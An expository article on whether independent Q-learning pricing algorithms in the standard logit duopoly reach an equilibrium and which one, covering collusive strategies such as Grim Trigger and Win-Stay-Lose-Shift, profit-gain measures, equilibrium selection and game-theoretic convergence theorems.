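# Whether Independent Pricing Algorithms Reach an Equilibrium, and Which One

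## The pricing game, the learning algorithms and the question

Algorithmic pricing means using software to set prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 algorithms helped to set the prices of about a third of the 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon. Some of these programs follow a fixed rule, such as matching the cheapest rival. Others learn by trying out prices, recording the profits and moving toward the prices that earned the most.

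Learning is harder when the rival is also learning, because each program faces a market that the other keeps changing. Their prices may settle, cycle or drift, and if they settle, they may be low or high. Competition authorities worry about high prices, and they have some reason to. Assad and co-authors found that margins in German petrol markets with two local sellers rose 28% when both adopted pricing software, a result Bichler and colleagues also report. A firm running such a program has a broader worry, because repeated price competition has many stable outcomes, some far more profitable than others, and programs that learn separately are not guaranteed to reach any of them.

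### Two firms and their customers

Most research on this problem uses one small model. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) ran learning algorithms in it and found that they reached high prices (*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*). Nisan and Zerah (2026) call the model the standard benchmark (*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*). Tests of language models as pricing agents use a close copy of it (*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, 2026).

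Two firms sell products that are substitutes but not identical. In each period both choose a price at the same moment. Customers then divide themselves between firm 1, firm 2 and buying nothing, according to a formula called logit demand. Firm 1's share of the customers is

q₁ = exp((a − p₁)/μ) / [exp((a − p₁)/μ) + exp((a − p₂)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the prices, a is the quality of the products and a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing. The parameter μ measures how different the two products look to customers; as it shrinks toward zero, the firm with the lower price takes nearly all the sales. Each unit costs c to supply (a constant marginal cost), so firm 1's profit is π₁ = (p₁ − c) × q₁.

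The standard parameter values are c = 1, a = 2, a₀ = 0 and μ = 0.25. If each firm picks its most profitable price given the other's, setting the derivative of profit to zero gives p − c = μ/(1 − q). The solution is a price of about 1.473, called the competitive or Bertrand-Nash price, and each firm earns a profit of 0.2229. The price is well above cost because the products differ and some customers will pay more for the one they like.

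Now suppose the firms choose a common price to maximise their joint profit. The condition becomes p − c = μ/(1 − 2q). The term 1 − 2q is the share of customers who buy nothing, and it replaces 1 − q because firms that raise prices together lose customers only to the option of not buying, while a firm that raises its price alone loses them to its rival as well. The solution is the monopoly price, about 1.925, with a profit of 0.3375 each, 51% more than under competition. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, also work out what happens when one firm charges each price:

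| Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.2229 | 0.2229 |
| 1.925 | 1.473 | 0.1180 | 0.3679 |
| 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.3375 | 0.3375 |

Any price above the competitive one counts as supracompetitive, whatever the reason for it.

### One round, and the same round again and again

Economists call a single round of price setting the stage game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no firm gains by changing only its own. If firms can choose any price, the stage game's only Nash equilibrium is for both to charge the competitive price. Joint monopoly pricing is not an equilibrium, because a firm whose rival charges 1.925 does best by charging about 1.66, which raises its profit from 0.3375 to about 0.412.

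In the repeated game, firms play the same round endlessly, so each can react to its rival's past prices. A strategy is a rule that turns past prices into the next price. Researchers usually limit the rule to one period of memory, so it depends only on the two prices of the last round, which together make up the state. They also restrict prices to a grid, which in the standard version has 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 states, and a strategy is a list of 225 prices, one for each state. Firms maximise total discounted profit, in which profit t periods ahead is multiplied by δ^t, with δ = 0.95 in the standard version.

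A Nash equilibrium of the repeated game is a pair of such rules where neither firm would gain by switching to another rule. Charging the competitive price forever, whatever the rival does, remains an equilibrium. Another is for both firms to charge 1.925 as long as both did so in the last round, and 1.473 otherwise. A firm that undercuts gains about 0.074 once, then loses 0.1146 in every later round, which at δ = 0.95 comes to about 2.18 in present value, so neither firm has a reason to undercut. An equilibrium like this, in which the threat of price cuts keeps prices above the competitive level, is called a collusive equilibrium. The folk theorem for repeated games implies that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes in this way, and even a version with only two prices has up to three symmetric equilibria.

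### Why a high price alone proves little

Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, defines collusion as firms' use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing from it. Harrington notes that a government price floor can also produce supracompetitive prices, but without collusion.

When learning algorithms set high prices, the usual alternative explanation to collusion is that they have failed to optimise. An algorithm that always charges 1.925 earns a good profit against a copy of itself, but any rival could undercut it every round without being punished. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, therefore separates unconditional high pricing from high pricing backed by punishment. Calvano and colleagues cite 2008 experiments by Waltman and Kaymak, in a related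 game where firms choose quantities, in which the algorithms restricted output even more when they had no memory and counted only the present round's profit. Without memory they could not punish, so they could not collude in Harrington's sense.

A price war after an undercut does not prove that the firms' strategies are an equilibrium. Den Boer and colleagues give an example with two prices, high and low. Firm 1 charges the low price only after a round in which it undercut firm 2, and firm 2 charges the low price only after a round in which firm 1 undercut it. Suppose both start at the high price and firm 1 is forced to undercut once. In the next round both charge the low price, and then both return to the high one. Firm 1 has earned less than if it had not undercut (for any δ above about 0.27), which looks like punishment followed by forgiveness. But the strategies are not an equilibrium,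 because firm 2 could undercut firm 1 in every round without any response, earning 0.3679 per round instead of the 0.3375 it earns from cooperating.

So the test has to cover every deviation by either firm, which is more than most experiments have checked. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) audited 1,024 trained pairs on the full 15-price grid and found that a one-round undercut usually lost money, but the best available deviation raised a firm's discounted profit by 17.5% on average.

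### How a Q-learning algorithm sets prices

The algorithm in most of these experiments is Q-learning. It keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each price, 3,375 cells in the standard version. Each cell holds an estimate of the long-run discounted profit from charging that price in that state and choosing the best-rated prices afterwards. After every round the algorithm updates one cell:

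Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, p) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, p′)]

Here s is the state before the round, p is the price the firm charged, π is the profit it earned, and s′ is the new state, which consists of the two prices just charged. The maximum is over all prices p′ in the row for s′, so it is the table's current estimate of the best long-run profit from that state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the new information gets. All other cells stay the same.

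Take the two-price version, with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95. Calvano and colleagues start each cell at the discounted profit the firm would make against a rival who picks prices at random. For the high price that is the average of 0.3375 and 0.1180, divided by 1 − 0.95, or 4.555. For the low price the same sum gives 5.908. Say both firms charged the high price last round and both happen to charge it again. The firm earns 0.3375, the new state is again "both high", and the best entry in that row is 5.908. The cell for the high price becomes

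0.85 × 4.555 + 0.15 × (0.3375 + 0.95 × 5.908) ≈ 4.764

The estimate has risen, but the estimate for the low price is still higher. If nothing else in the table changed, the firm would need 22 such rounds before the high price had the higher estimate. A firm that always chose the price with the highest estimate in its table would never charge the high price.

The algorithm therefore has to explore. With probability ε it picks a price at random, with all prices equally likely; otherwise it picks the price with the highest entry in the current row. This probability falls over time as ε = exp(−βt), where t is the number of periods so far. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues study most closely, β is 0.000004. The firm chooses entirely at random at first, 67% of the time after 100,000 periods, and about 2% of the time after a million. Random choices alone then visit each cell about 20 times.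 Slower decay would fill in the table more thoroughly, but each firm's experiments also add noise to the data its rival learns from. Once the highest-rated price in every state has stopped changing, the algorithm has a fixed rule for choosing its next price based on past prices, called its limit strategy.

An independent learner learns from its own profits and the prices it sees, without communicating with rivals or modelling how they learn. Claus and Boutilier's *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* contrasts learners that ignore other agents with learners that try to estimate the others' strategies. The Q-learning firm sees its rival's last price but treats it as just another market condition. A lone Q-learner in a stable environment finds the best policy if it explores enough, but a rival that is also learning makes the environment unstable. According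 to the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an independent learner may then fail to converge outside a few special settings.

Independence here describes the learning. Two firms that buy identical software from the same vendor still run independent learners.

### Measuring the outcome

The usual yardstick is the profit gain, written Δ:

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

where π̄ is the average profit per firm after learning has settled, πᴺ the competitive profit and πᴹ the monopoly profit. Competition gives 0 and monopoly pricing by both firms gives 1. If both firms charge 1.70, each earns about 0.304, so Δ = (0.304 − 0.2229)/(0.3375 − 0.2229), or about 0.71. That price is only halfway between the competitive and the monopoly price. Some authors, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso among them, report an index built on prices, which would be 0.50 here, and the two numbers are easy to confuse.

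Δ can mislead in other ways too. Because the grid skips the exact competitive price, two firms at the grid price just above it already have a Δ of about 0.12. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that two firms picking prices from the grid at random earn 0.2799 each on average, which gives a Δ of about 0.50 without any learning. Δ is also an average, so it hides how the firms share the profit. When one firm charges 1.925 and the other 1.473, Δ is 0.17, although the lower-priced firm earns more than the monopoly profit and the other earns about half the competitive profit.

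Den Boer and colleagues add a more serious objection. Δ ignores profits earned before the algorithms settle, which takes hundreds of thousands of periods. At δ = 0.95, everything a firm earns after period 165 adds less than 0.1% to its discounted total, so the later gains barely affect the firm's stated objective. This objection depends partly on the choice of δ. Frick calculates that with half-hour periods even δ = 0.99 implies a yearly discount factor of around 10⁻⁷⁷, which no real firm uses. But learning is still slow, since a million hourly price changes take more than a century.

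### Three questions, and two kinds of symmetry

Calvano and colleagues count a Q-learning run as settled when each firm's highest-rated price in every state has stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive periods. This is a practical criterion, and those prices could still change later.

To test whether the resting point is an equilibrium, one computes whether either firm could do better by changing its limit strategy while the other's stays the same. Two algorithms can settle simply because they have stopped exploring, so the resting point may fail this test.

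Competitive pricing forever and monopoly pricing sustained by the threat of retaliation are both equilibria, but a firm earns 51% more under monopoly pricing. Economists call the process that leads to one equilibrium rather than another "equilibrium selection". There is still no comprehensive theory of when learning algorithms converge to an equilibrium, as Bichler and colleagues observe, so in many settings researchers have to run the algorithms and test the result.

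The answers may depend on whether the firms and their algorithms are symmetric. Firms are symmetric when they have the same costs and face the same demand. Algorithms are symmetric when they use the same method, settings, price grid and starting time. A low-cost firm and a high-cost firm can run identical software, and two identical firms can run different programs, or the same program but update prices at different times, as in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026).

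The standard experiments assume that both the firms and their algorithms are symmetric, and the second assumption is much harder to defend. Rivals may well have similar costs, but it is harder to explain why they would launch the same program on the same day with the same learning rate. In the 2026 journal version of *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer and colleagues argue that this much synchronisation suggests the need for an explicit cartel agreement.

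## Finding the equilibria of a small pricing game

If a pricing game is small enough, a firm can list its equilibria before running any algorithm. Den Boer and colleagues shrink the standard game by allowing each firm only two prices: the monopoly price of 1.925, written C for "cooperate", and the competitive price of 1.473, written D for "defect". The four possible profits then have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, and game theorists have standard letters for them:

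| | Rival charges C | Rival charges D |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges C | R = 0.3375 | S = 0.1180 |
| Firm charges D | T = 0.3679 | P = 0.2229 |

In a single round, D earns more than C whatever the rival charges, so the only equilibrium of the stage game is for both firms to charge D, though repeating the game adds others.

### Sixteen strategies and three equilibria

With one period of memory, a strategy specifies a price for each of the four states (C,C), (C,D), (D,C) and (D,D), where the firm's own last price comes first. Two possible prices in each of four states give 16 strategies per firm and 256 pairs of strategies. A strategy can be written as four letters, one for each state in that order, so CDDD means charging C after (C,C) and D after any other state.

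If the rival's strategy is fixed, a firm faces a market with four states and unchanging rules, so it can calculate its best reply exactly. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if each is a best reply to the other. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) represents this as a graph with an arrow from each strategy to its best reply. An equilibrium is either a strategy whose arrow points back to itself or two strategies whose arrows point at each other. Because the firms are identical, 16 best-reply calculations cover all 256 pairs.

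Den Boer and colleagues ran this enumeration and found between one and three equilibria, depending on how patient the firms are and how much they explore. In each equilibrium, both firms use the same strategy. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, had already found the same three by algebra for firms that do not explore. The table lists these three and two famous strategies that are not equilibria.

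| Strategy | Code | Rule | Equilibrium against itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-Defect | DDDD | Always charge D | Always |
| Grim Trigger | CDDD | Charge C only if both did last round | If δ is above about 0.21 |
| Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | CDDC | Charge C if both charged the same price last round | If δ is above about 0.27 |
| Tit-for-Tat | CDCD | Copy the rival's last price | No |
| All-Cooperate | CCCC | Always charge C | No |

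All-Cooperate is not an equilibrium because a rival could undercut it forever. Under Tit-for-Tat, if both firms start at C, each earns 0.3375 per round, and at δ = 0.95 neither gains by undercutting. But if one of them charges D by accident, each firm then copies the other's last price, so they take turns undercutting each other and average 0.243 per round. Either firm would do better to accept one bad round and go back to C, so copying the rival is not a best reply in that state.

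The test therefore requires a best reply in all four states, including states that the pair would never reach if neither algorithm deviated from its strategy. Game theorists call an equilibrium that passes this test subgame perfect. It is the right test here because algorithms deviate from their strategies when they explore.

### How patient the firms must be

Both firms playing All-Defect is an equilibrium at any δ. If the rival always charges D, a firm that charges C earns 0.1049 less that round and gains nothing in later rounds.

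For Grim Trigger, suppose both firms charged C last round. A firm that undercuts gains T − R = 0.0304 once, and then both charge D forever, which costs it R − P = 0.1146 in every later round. The discounted value of that loss is δ/(1 − δ) × (R − P). Undercutting does not pay if this exceeds T − R, which simplifies to

δ > (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.0304/0.1450 ≈ 0.21

In the other three states the rival is going to charge D anyway, so D is the best reply there too.

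Win-Stay-Lose-Shift has a milder punishment. After an undercut both firms charge D for one round, which makes the state (D,D), and then both return to C. The undercutting firm gains T − R now and loses R − P once, a round later, so it needs

δ > (T − R)/(R − P) = 0.0304/0.1146 ≈ 0.27

The standard discount factor, δ = 0.95, is well above both thresholds. But the two-price game makes collusion look easier to sustain than it is, because it leaves out the most profitable undercut, a price of about 1.66. Allowing that price raises the Grim Trigger threshold to about 0.39.

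The designer of an algorithm partly determines this list of equilibria in advance. If the algorithms had no memory of last round's prices, only All-Defect would remain. Den Boer and colleagues call the collusive equilibria "pre-programmed" because they result from the chosen states, prices and exploration schedule, and from both firms using the same algorithm.

### What exploration does to the list

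If the rival explores by choosing at random with probability ε, half of its random choices match what it would have done anyway, so it departs from its strategy with probability ε/2. Den Boer and colleagues give the conditions, which can be rearranged as follows.

Grim Trigger: δ > [2(T − R) + ε(R + P − S − T)] / [(1 − ε)(2 − ε)(T − P)]

Win-Stay-Lose-Shift: δ > [2(T − R) + ε(R + P − S − T)] / [(1 − ε)(2(R − P) − ε(R + T − P − S))]

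Grim Trigger also has an upper limit on δ, but it matters only above about 0.999.

Both fractions have the same numerator, which is twice the immediate gain from charging D when the rival means to charge C. Exploration raises that gain because D earns 0.0304 more than C if the rival charges C and 0.1049 more if the rival happens to charge D. The denominators shrink as ε grows because the rival's random price cuts interrupt cooperation, which makes it worth less, and its random high prices weaken the punishment. These effects are larger for Win-Stay-Lose-Shift because it punishes for only one round.

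At δ = 0.95, Grim Trigger is an equilibrium only if ε is below 0.515, and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift only if ε is below 0.292. Above 0.515, All-Defect is the only equilibrium. Since Q-learning starts with ε close to 1, neither collusive equilibrium exists when learning begins. Under the schedule den Boer and colleagues use for this game (ε = exp(−0.0001t)), Grim Trigger becomes an equilibrium around period 6,633 and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift around period 12,308.

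Like Q-learning, these conditions account for the rival's random prices but not the firm's own. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) studies a related algorithm that also accounts for its own exploration, and still finds a range of δ and ε in which All-Defect and Grim Trigger are both equilibria.

An equilibrium does not guarantee high prices. If both firms explore with ε = 0.1 and otherwise keep to their strategies, two Grim Trigger firms both charge C in only 2.5% of rounds, because one random price cut ends cooperation and only two simultaneous random C's restart it. Two Win-Stay-Lose-Shift firms both charge C in about 82% of rounds. Den Boer and colleagues note that Win-Stay-Lose-Shift is the only candidate if collusion must survive a single defection to count.

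### When the two firms' strategies do not match

Each collusive strategy works well when both firms use it, but two firms that learn separately may not settle on the same one. Suppose firm 1 settles on Win-Stay-Lose-Shift and firm 2 on Grim Trigger. The figures below come from applying these two rules to the profits above, not from a published paper.

As long as both firms charge C, each earns 0.3375 and there is no sign of trouble. Then firm 1 cuts its price once:

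| Round | Firm 1 charges | Firm 2 charges | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the cut) | D | C | 0.3679 | 0.1180 |
| 2 | D | D | 0.2229 | 0.2229 |
| 3 | C | D | 0.1180 | 0.3679 |
| 4 | D | D | 0.2229 | 0.2229 |
| 5 | C | D | 0.1180 | 0.3679 |

After (D,D), firm 1 tries to restart cooperation, but firm 2 never joins in, and the last two rows repeat forever. Firm 1 averages about 0.170 per round, which is less than it would earn under plain competition. Firm 2 averages about 0.295, which is less than the 0.3375 it earned before the cut. It makes no difference which firm cuts first.

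Both firms now have a reason to change strategies, and the result depends on who changes first. Firm 2's best reply to Win-Stay-Lose-Shift is Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, and if only firm 2 switches, both firms return to C within two rounds. Firm 1's best reply to Grim Trigger is Grim Trigger, and if only firm 1 switches, both charge D from then on. If both switch at the same time, they trade strategies and the cycle continues, with firm 2 now earning 0.170.

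So a firm can use a strategy that is part of a collusive equilibrium and still earn less than the competitive profit. An analyst looking only at the prices before the cut would not see the problem.

### More prices and longer memory

Enumerating every pair of strategies quickly becomes infeasible as the number of prices grows. With m prices there are m² states and m to the power m² strategies per firm. Three prices give 19,683 strategies per firm and 387,420,489 pairs. For the standard 15 prices, den Boer and colleagues report that the number of pairs has 530 digits. Checking whether one pair is an equilibrium is still easy, since it takes two best-reply calculations with 225 states each, but finding all the equilibria by brute force is not possible.

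Longer memory has a similar effect. If firms with two prices remember two rounds, there are 16 states and 65,536 strategies, and new equilibria appear. One is a delayed Grim Trigger, which charges C only if both firms charged C two rounds ago. According to *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021), this strategy is an equilibrium if δ exceeds the square root of (T − R)/(T − P), which is about 0.46 with these profits. After one price cut, two firms using this strategy would alternate between high and low prices forever.

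The folk theorem describes which average profits the firms can earn in equilibrium. A pair of average profits is feasible if the firms could reach it by some mix of price pairs over time. It is individually rational if each firm gets more than its rival could hold it down to by pricing as harshly as possible. In the theorem's usual form, every feasible and individually rational pair is an equilibrium outcome if the firms are patient enough. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) gives a finite-memory version, in which some equilibrium comes as close as one likes to any such pair when δ is close enough to 1.

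These equilibria can be very unequal. In the two-price game, suppose both firms charge C in odd rounds, and in even rounds firm 1 charges C while firm 2 charges D. Firm 1's profit averages 0.228 and firm 2's averages 0.353. Firm 1 earns barely more than the competitive profit, but at δ = 0.95 the threat that firm 2 will charge D forever is enough to keep it from deviating, provided the firms remember the whole history. On the 15-price grid, some equilibria may even give a firm less than the competitive profit, because a rival charging the lowest price can hold its profit down to about 0.204.

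Restricting firms to one period of memory does not necessarily narrow the set of equilibria. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (*Repeated games with one-memory*, 2009) prove that the folk theorem still holds for sufficiently patient players if their set of actions is rich enough. Roughly, firms can then use tiny price differences to record information that would otherwise require a longer memory. The list of equilibria has only three entries in large part because the game has only two prices.

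A price grid can also add equilibria to the stage game, which has only one when prices are continuous. Nisan and Zerah repeatedly eliminate any price that earns less than some other price whatever the rival charges, and prove that only prices within two grid steps of the competitive price can survive. Any equilibrium of the stage game must therefore lie in that band. On the standard grid the band holds four prices, and checking them shows two equilibria, one with both firms at 1.466 and one with both at 1.505. If both charge 1.505, a firm that drops to 1.466 loses profit, though only about 0.00007. The Δ of 0.12 at the higher price can therefore be sustained without punishment.

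Other demand models give similar results. For linear demand, *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) proves that only the two grid prices on either side of the continuous equilibrium can survive a comparable elimination. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) reports two equilibria, at prices of 2.0282 and 2.1291, in a market where the cheapest firm takes every sale, cost is 2, and firms choose among 100 prices. The margin over cost is more than four times as large in the second equilibrium.

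### Three classical ways to pick one

Economists faced the problem of too many equilibria long before pricing algorithms existed. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for choosing among equilibria that people still use. One is payoff dominance, which predicts that players will settle on the equilibrium that gives every player more than the alternatives.

In the two-price game this rules out All-Defect, but it cannot separate Grim Trigger from Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, since a pair of firms using either strategy earns 0.3375 each per round without exploration. The choice between these two caused the mismatch above. Exploration separates them. At ε = 0.1, a pair of Win-Stay-Lose-Shift firms averages about 0.318 each, compared with about 0.228 for a pair of Grim Trigger firms.

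The other criterion, risk dominance, favours the strategy that is safer when a player does not know what the other will do. Of two strategies, the risk-dominant one earns more against a rival who is equally likely to use either. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Vespa, Weidman and Wilson, 2021) applies this to Grim Trigger and All-Defect. Compared with All-Defect, Grim Trigger loses 0.1049 once against an All-Defect rival and gains about 2.147 in present value against a Grim Trigger rival at δ = 0.95. Grim Trigger therefore has the higher expected profit if the firm puts the chance of facing Grim Trigger above 0.1049/(0.1049 + 2.147), or about 4.7%. This is far below 50%, so Grim Trigger is risk-dominant, as it is for any δ above about 0.54.

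The same calculation gives the opposite result for Win-Stay-Lose-Shift. A firm that uses it against All-Defect keeps trying to restart cooperation and loses 0.1049 every second round. At δ = 0.95, a firm should choose Win-Stay-Lose-Shift over All-Defect only if it thinks its rival is at least 57% likely to choose it too, and this threshold does not fall below 55% however patient the firm is. Win-Stay-Lose-Shift is therefore the riskier collusive strategy to adopt alone, although it recovers best from accidents.

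The third answer is the focal point, an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. People who cannot communicate often manage to coordinate on an option that stands out, such as a round number or an equal split. For two identical firms, the joint monopoly price is an obvious candidate, but it is no longer obvious when their costs differ. The standard 15-price grid does not include the monopoly price, and the nearest price on it is 1.931.

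All three were designed for players who think about each other. A payoff-dominant equilibrium appeals to a player who expects it to appeal to the other, and a focal point works only if both players notice the same thing. Experiments by Vespa and colleagues support this. In one version of the game, people cooperated in under 1% of later rounds, but in 80% when they could exchange messages before playing.

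A Q-learning algorithm has no such expectations because it does not model its rival. The grid price nearest the monopoly price is just one of fifteen columns in its table. Two separate learners cannot deliberately coordinate on the more profitable equilibrium if neither has a representation of an equilibrium.

Risk dominance holds up best under this objection because it also has a meaning that does not involve beliefs. *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games* notes that in symmetric games with two players and two strategies, the risk-dominant strategy has the larger basin of attraction, meaning that a process in which more profitable strategies spread will reach it from more starting points. But Q-learners follow a different process, choosing among 16 strategies by updating one table entry at a time, and their results do not follow this ranking. In den Boer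 and colleagues' two-price simulations, 41% of runs ended with both firms using Win-Stay-Lose-Shift and only 3.6% with both using All-Defect.

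## What theory guarantees about learning an equilibrium

No theoretical result guaranteed that those Q-learners would reach an equilibrium. Guarantees exist for a single Q-learner and for several learners in certain kinds of game, which include price competition without memory but not price competition with memory.

### Why the proof for one learner does not cover two

Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that a single Q-learner finds the best policy. Their proof requires an environment with fixed rules, where the current state and chosen price determine the probabilities of each profit and next state. The learner must also keep trying every price in every state forever, and its learning rate must fall toward zero, but not too fast. Then only one table has entries that are all consistent with each other, and the updates move the estimates toward it. Errors shrink because each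 update multiplies any error in the next state's value by the discount factor δ, which is less than one.

When the rival is also learning, the correct table changes with the rival's strategy. In the two-price game at δ = 0.95, suppose both firms charged C last round. If the rival plays Grim Trigger, charging C again is worth 6.75 and charging D about 4.60. If the rival always charges D, C is worth about 4.35 and D about 4.46. The best price in this state therefore depends on the rival's strategy, which changes whenever two entries in the rival's table swap rank. The firm's own experiments can cause that swap, so each firm helps to change the table that the other is trying to learn.

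The standard pricing experiments don't meet even the conditions that guarantee convergence for a single learner. When the exploration decay rate β is 0.000004, a firm makes only about 250,000 random choices in total, however long the experiment runs. Its learning rate also never falls.

The proof still implies that if both firms' strategies stopped changing while both kept exploring, those strategies would have to be an equilibrium, because each firm would face fixed rules and would eventually learn a best reply to the other. But the proof gives no reason to expect the strategies to stop changing, and in the experiments the exploration also fades out.

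### Learning without knowing the rival's profits

An independent learner does not know its rival's profit function. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that this lack of knowledge alone rules out a general guarantee of reaching Nash equilibrium, however the players adjust.

Hart and Mas-Colell describe play by a state x, which lists every player's current strategy, usually a mixed strategy (a probability for each action). A learning rule is a differential equation, dx/dt = F(x), for how the state changes. The rule is uncoupled if the change in each player's strategy depends on the state and that player's own payoffs, but not on anyone else's payoffs. The theorem concerns families of games in which every game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. A rule is Nash-convergent for a family if it leads to the equilibrium from every starting point in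 every game. Hart and Mas-Colell also require F to be continuously differentiable and the equilibrium to be stable in a strict sense, meaning that all eigenvalues of the Jacobian matrix there (the matrix of F's partial derivatives) have negative real parts. They give examples of games for which no uncoupled rule is Nash-convergent on any family that contains all nearby games.

One of their two proofs uses a three-player game from James Jordan. Each player picks one of two actions. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, every player picks each action with probability 1/2.

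If player 1 moves to a probability of 0.51 and the others stay at 1/2, a small change in player 3's payoffs makes this new point the equilibrium, because player 1's probabilities only have to leave player 3 indifferent. A convergent rule rests at the equilibrium, so player 1 does not move from that point in the changed game. Player 1 does not move there in the original game either, because the rule is uncoupled and player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games. Player 1's speed therefore stays at zero as player 1's own probability changes, and the same argument applies to the other two players. All three diagonal entries of the Jacobian are zero, so the eigenvalues add up to zero and cannot all have negative real parts.

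In these games, at least, the difficulty would disappear if players knew each other's payoffs, because they could compute the equilibrium and move straight toward it.

The theorem shows that no uncoupled rule is guaranteed to converge across a family of games, but such a rule can still converge in a particular game or a special family. The theorem does not cover random rules or rules that use more of the past than the state contains. Q-learning is uncoupled, but it is random and keeps a table of value estimates, so the theorem does not prove that Q-learners fail in a pricing game. It does explain why nobody has found a simple adaptive rule that converges to equilibrium in every game.

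### When the players share everything they know

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, drop the restriction on information. Their learning rules may use every player's payoffs. The rules must be continuous, deterministic and memoryless, so that the current mixed strategies alone determine where play goes next. Convergence means that the Nash equilibria are exactly the points to which play can keep returning, even if an adversary adds arbitrarily small errors along the way. The journal version, *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (2023), gives a game in which no such rule converges. The row player's payoff comes first:

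| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Centre | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

This game has infinitely many equilibria, which form a closed loop of six line segments. If every path led to the loop, the rule would continuously shrink the whole space of strategy pairs into a thin ring around it. That is impossible because the ring has a hole, the space doesn't, and a continuous motion of this kind cannot create one. So some starting points never lead to the equilibria. The Conley index, a topological description of attracting sets, makes this argument exact and implies that the rule must also have a resting point that is not an equilibrium.

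Such loops depend on exact ties between payoffs, which almost no game has. For games without such ties, Milionis and colleagues construct a rule that converges, but setting it up takes exponential time unless computing equilibria turns out to be easy. They also find a set of games with positive measure where no rule converges, in their sense, to approximate equilibria, even when the allowed approximation error is as large as about 0.09 on payoffs from 0 to 1.

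Even when play does not reach an equilibrium, theory can partly describe where it ends up. Replicator dynamics is a rule that makes actions with higher payoffs more likely. According to *Swim till You Sink* (2024), each long-run set under this rule contains at least one "sink equilibrium", a group of outcomes that players cannot leave through profitable moves made one at a time.

### Random search and its cost

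Neither theorem applies to rules that use randomness. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that random experiments and a memory of two rounds are enough to reach a pure equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises) whenever one exists. Talebi's *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013) describes the rule. If no player changed action between the last two rounds and a player's own action was a best reply, that player repeats it. Otherwise the player picks at random.

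On the standard 15-price grid, two of the 225 price pairs are equilibria of the stage game. Two firms using this rule would need roughly 25,000 rounds on average to play one of those pairs twice in a row, or nearly three years if prices change hourly. Each firm would also need to know its own profit function to recognise a best reply.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young's regret testing also handles equilibria in mixed strategies, and one version requires players to know only their own profits. Each player picks a mixed strategy at random and keeps it for a fixed number of rounds. The player then works out how much more, on average, the best single action would have earned over those rounds. If this shortfall exceeds a threshold, the player draws a new strategy at random, and otherwise keeps the old one. Players close to an equilibrium have small shortfalls, so they tend to keep their strategies.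 Talebi reports that this leads to Nash play in nearly all rounds in every two-player game.

Convergence can be very slow. In a later version by Fabrizio Germano and Gábor Lugosi, the number of rounds needed to get within ε of an equilibrium grows like 1/ε raised to a power proportional to the total number of actions. Two firms with 15 prices each have 30 actions in total, so if the constant of proportionality were 1, getting within 0.1 of an equilibrium would take on the order of 10³⁰ rounds.

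Searches like these also don't favour one equilibrium over another. Talebi tried a version of regret testing on a game with several equilibria and found that it settled near whichever one it reached first. Suppose two firms searched this way over the 16 memory rules of the two-price game, trying each pair of rules long enough to see whether either firm could do better. They would end up both using All-Defect about as often as both using Grim Trigger or both using Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, although All-Defect earns a third less. Researchers have designed other learning rules that favour particular equilibria.

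### What low regret achieves

Many practical algorithms aim for no regret, a more modest goal than equilibrium. A firm's regret after T rounds is the profit it would have earned by charging the best single price in every round, given the prices its rival actually charged, minus the profit it did earn. An algorithm has no regret if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round goes to zero.

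If both firms use a no-regret algorithm, the frequencies of the price pairs approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over price pairs under which neither firm would gain, on average, by committing in advance to one fixed price. Every Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but so are many other distributions.

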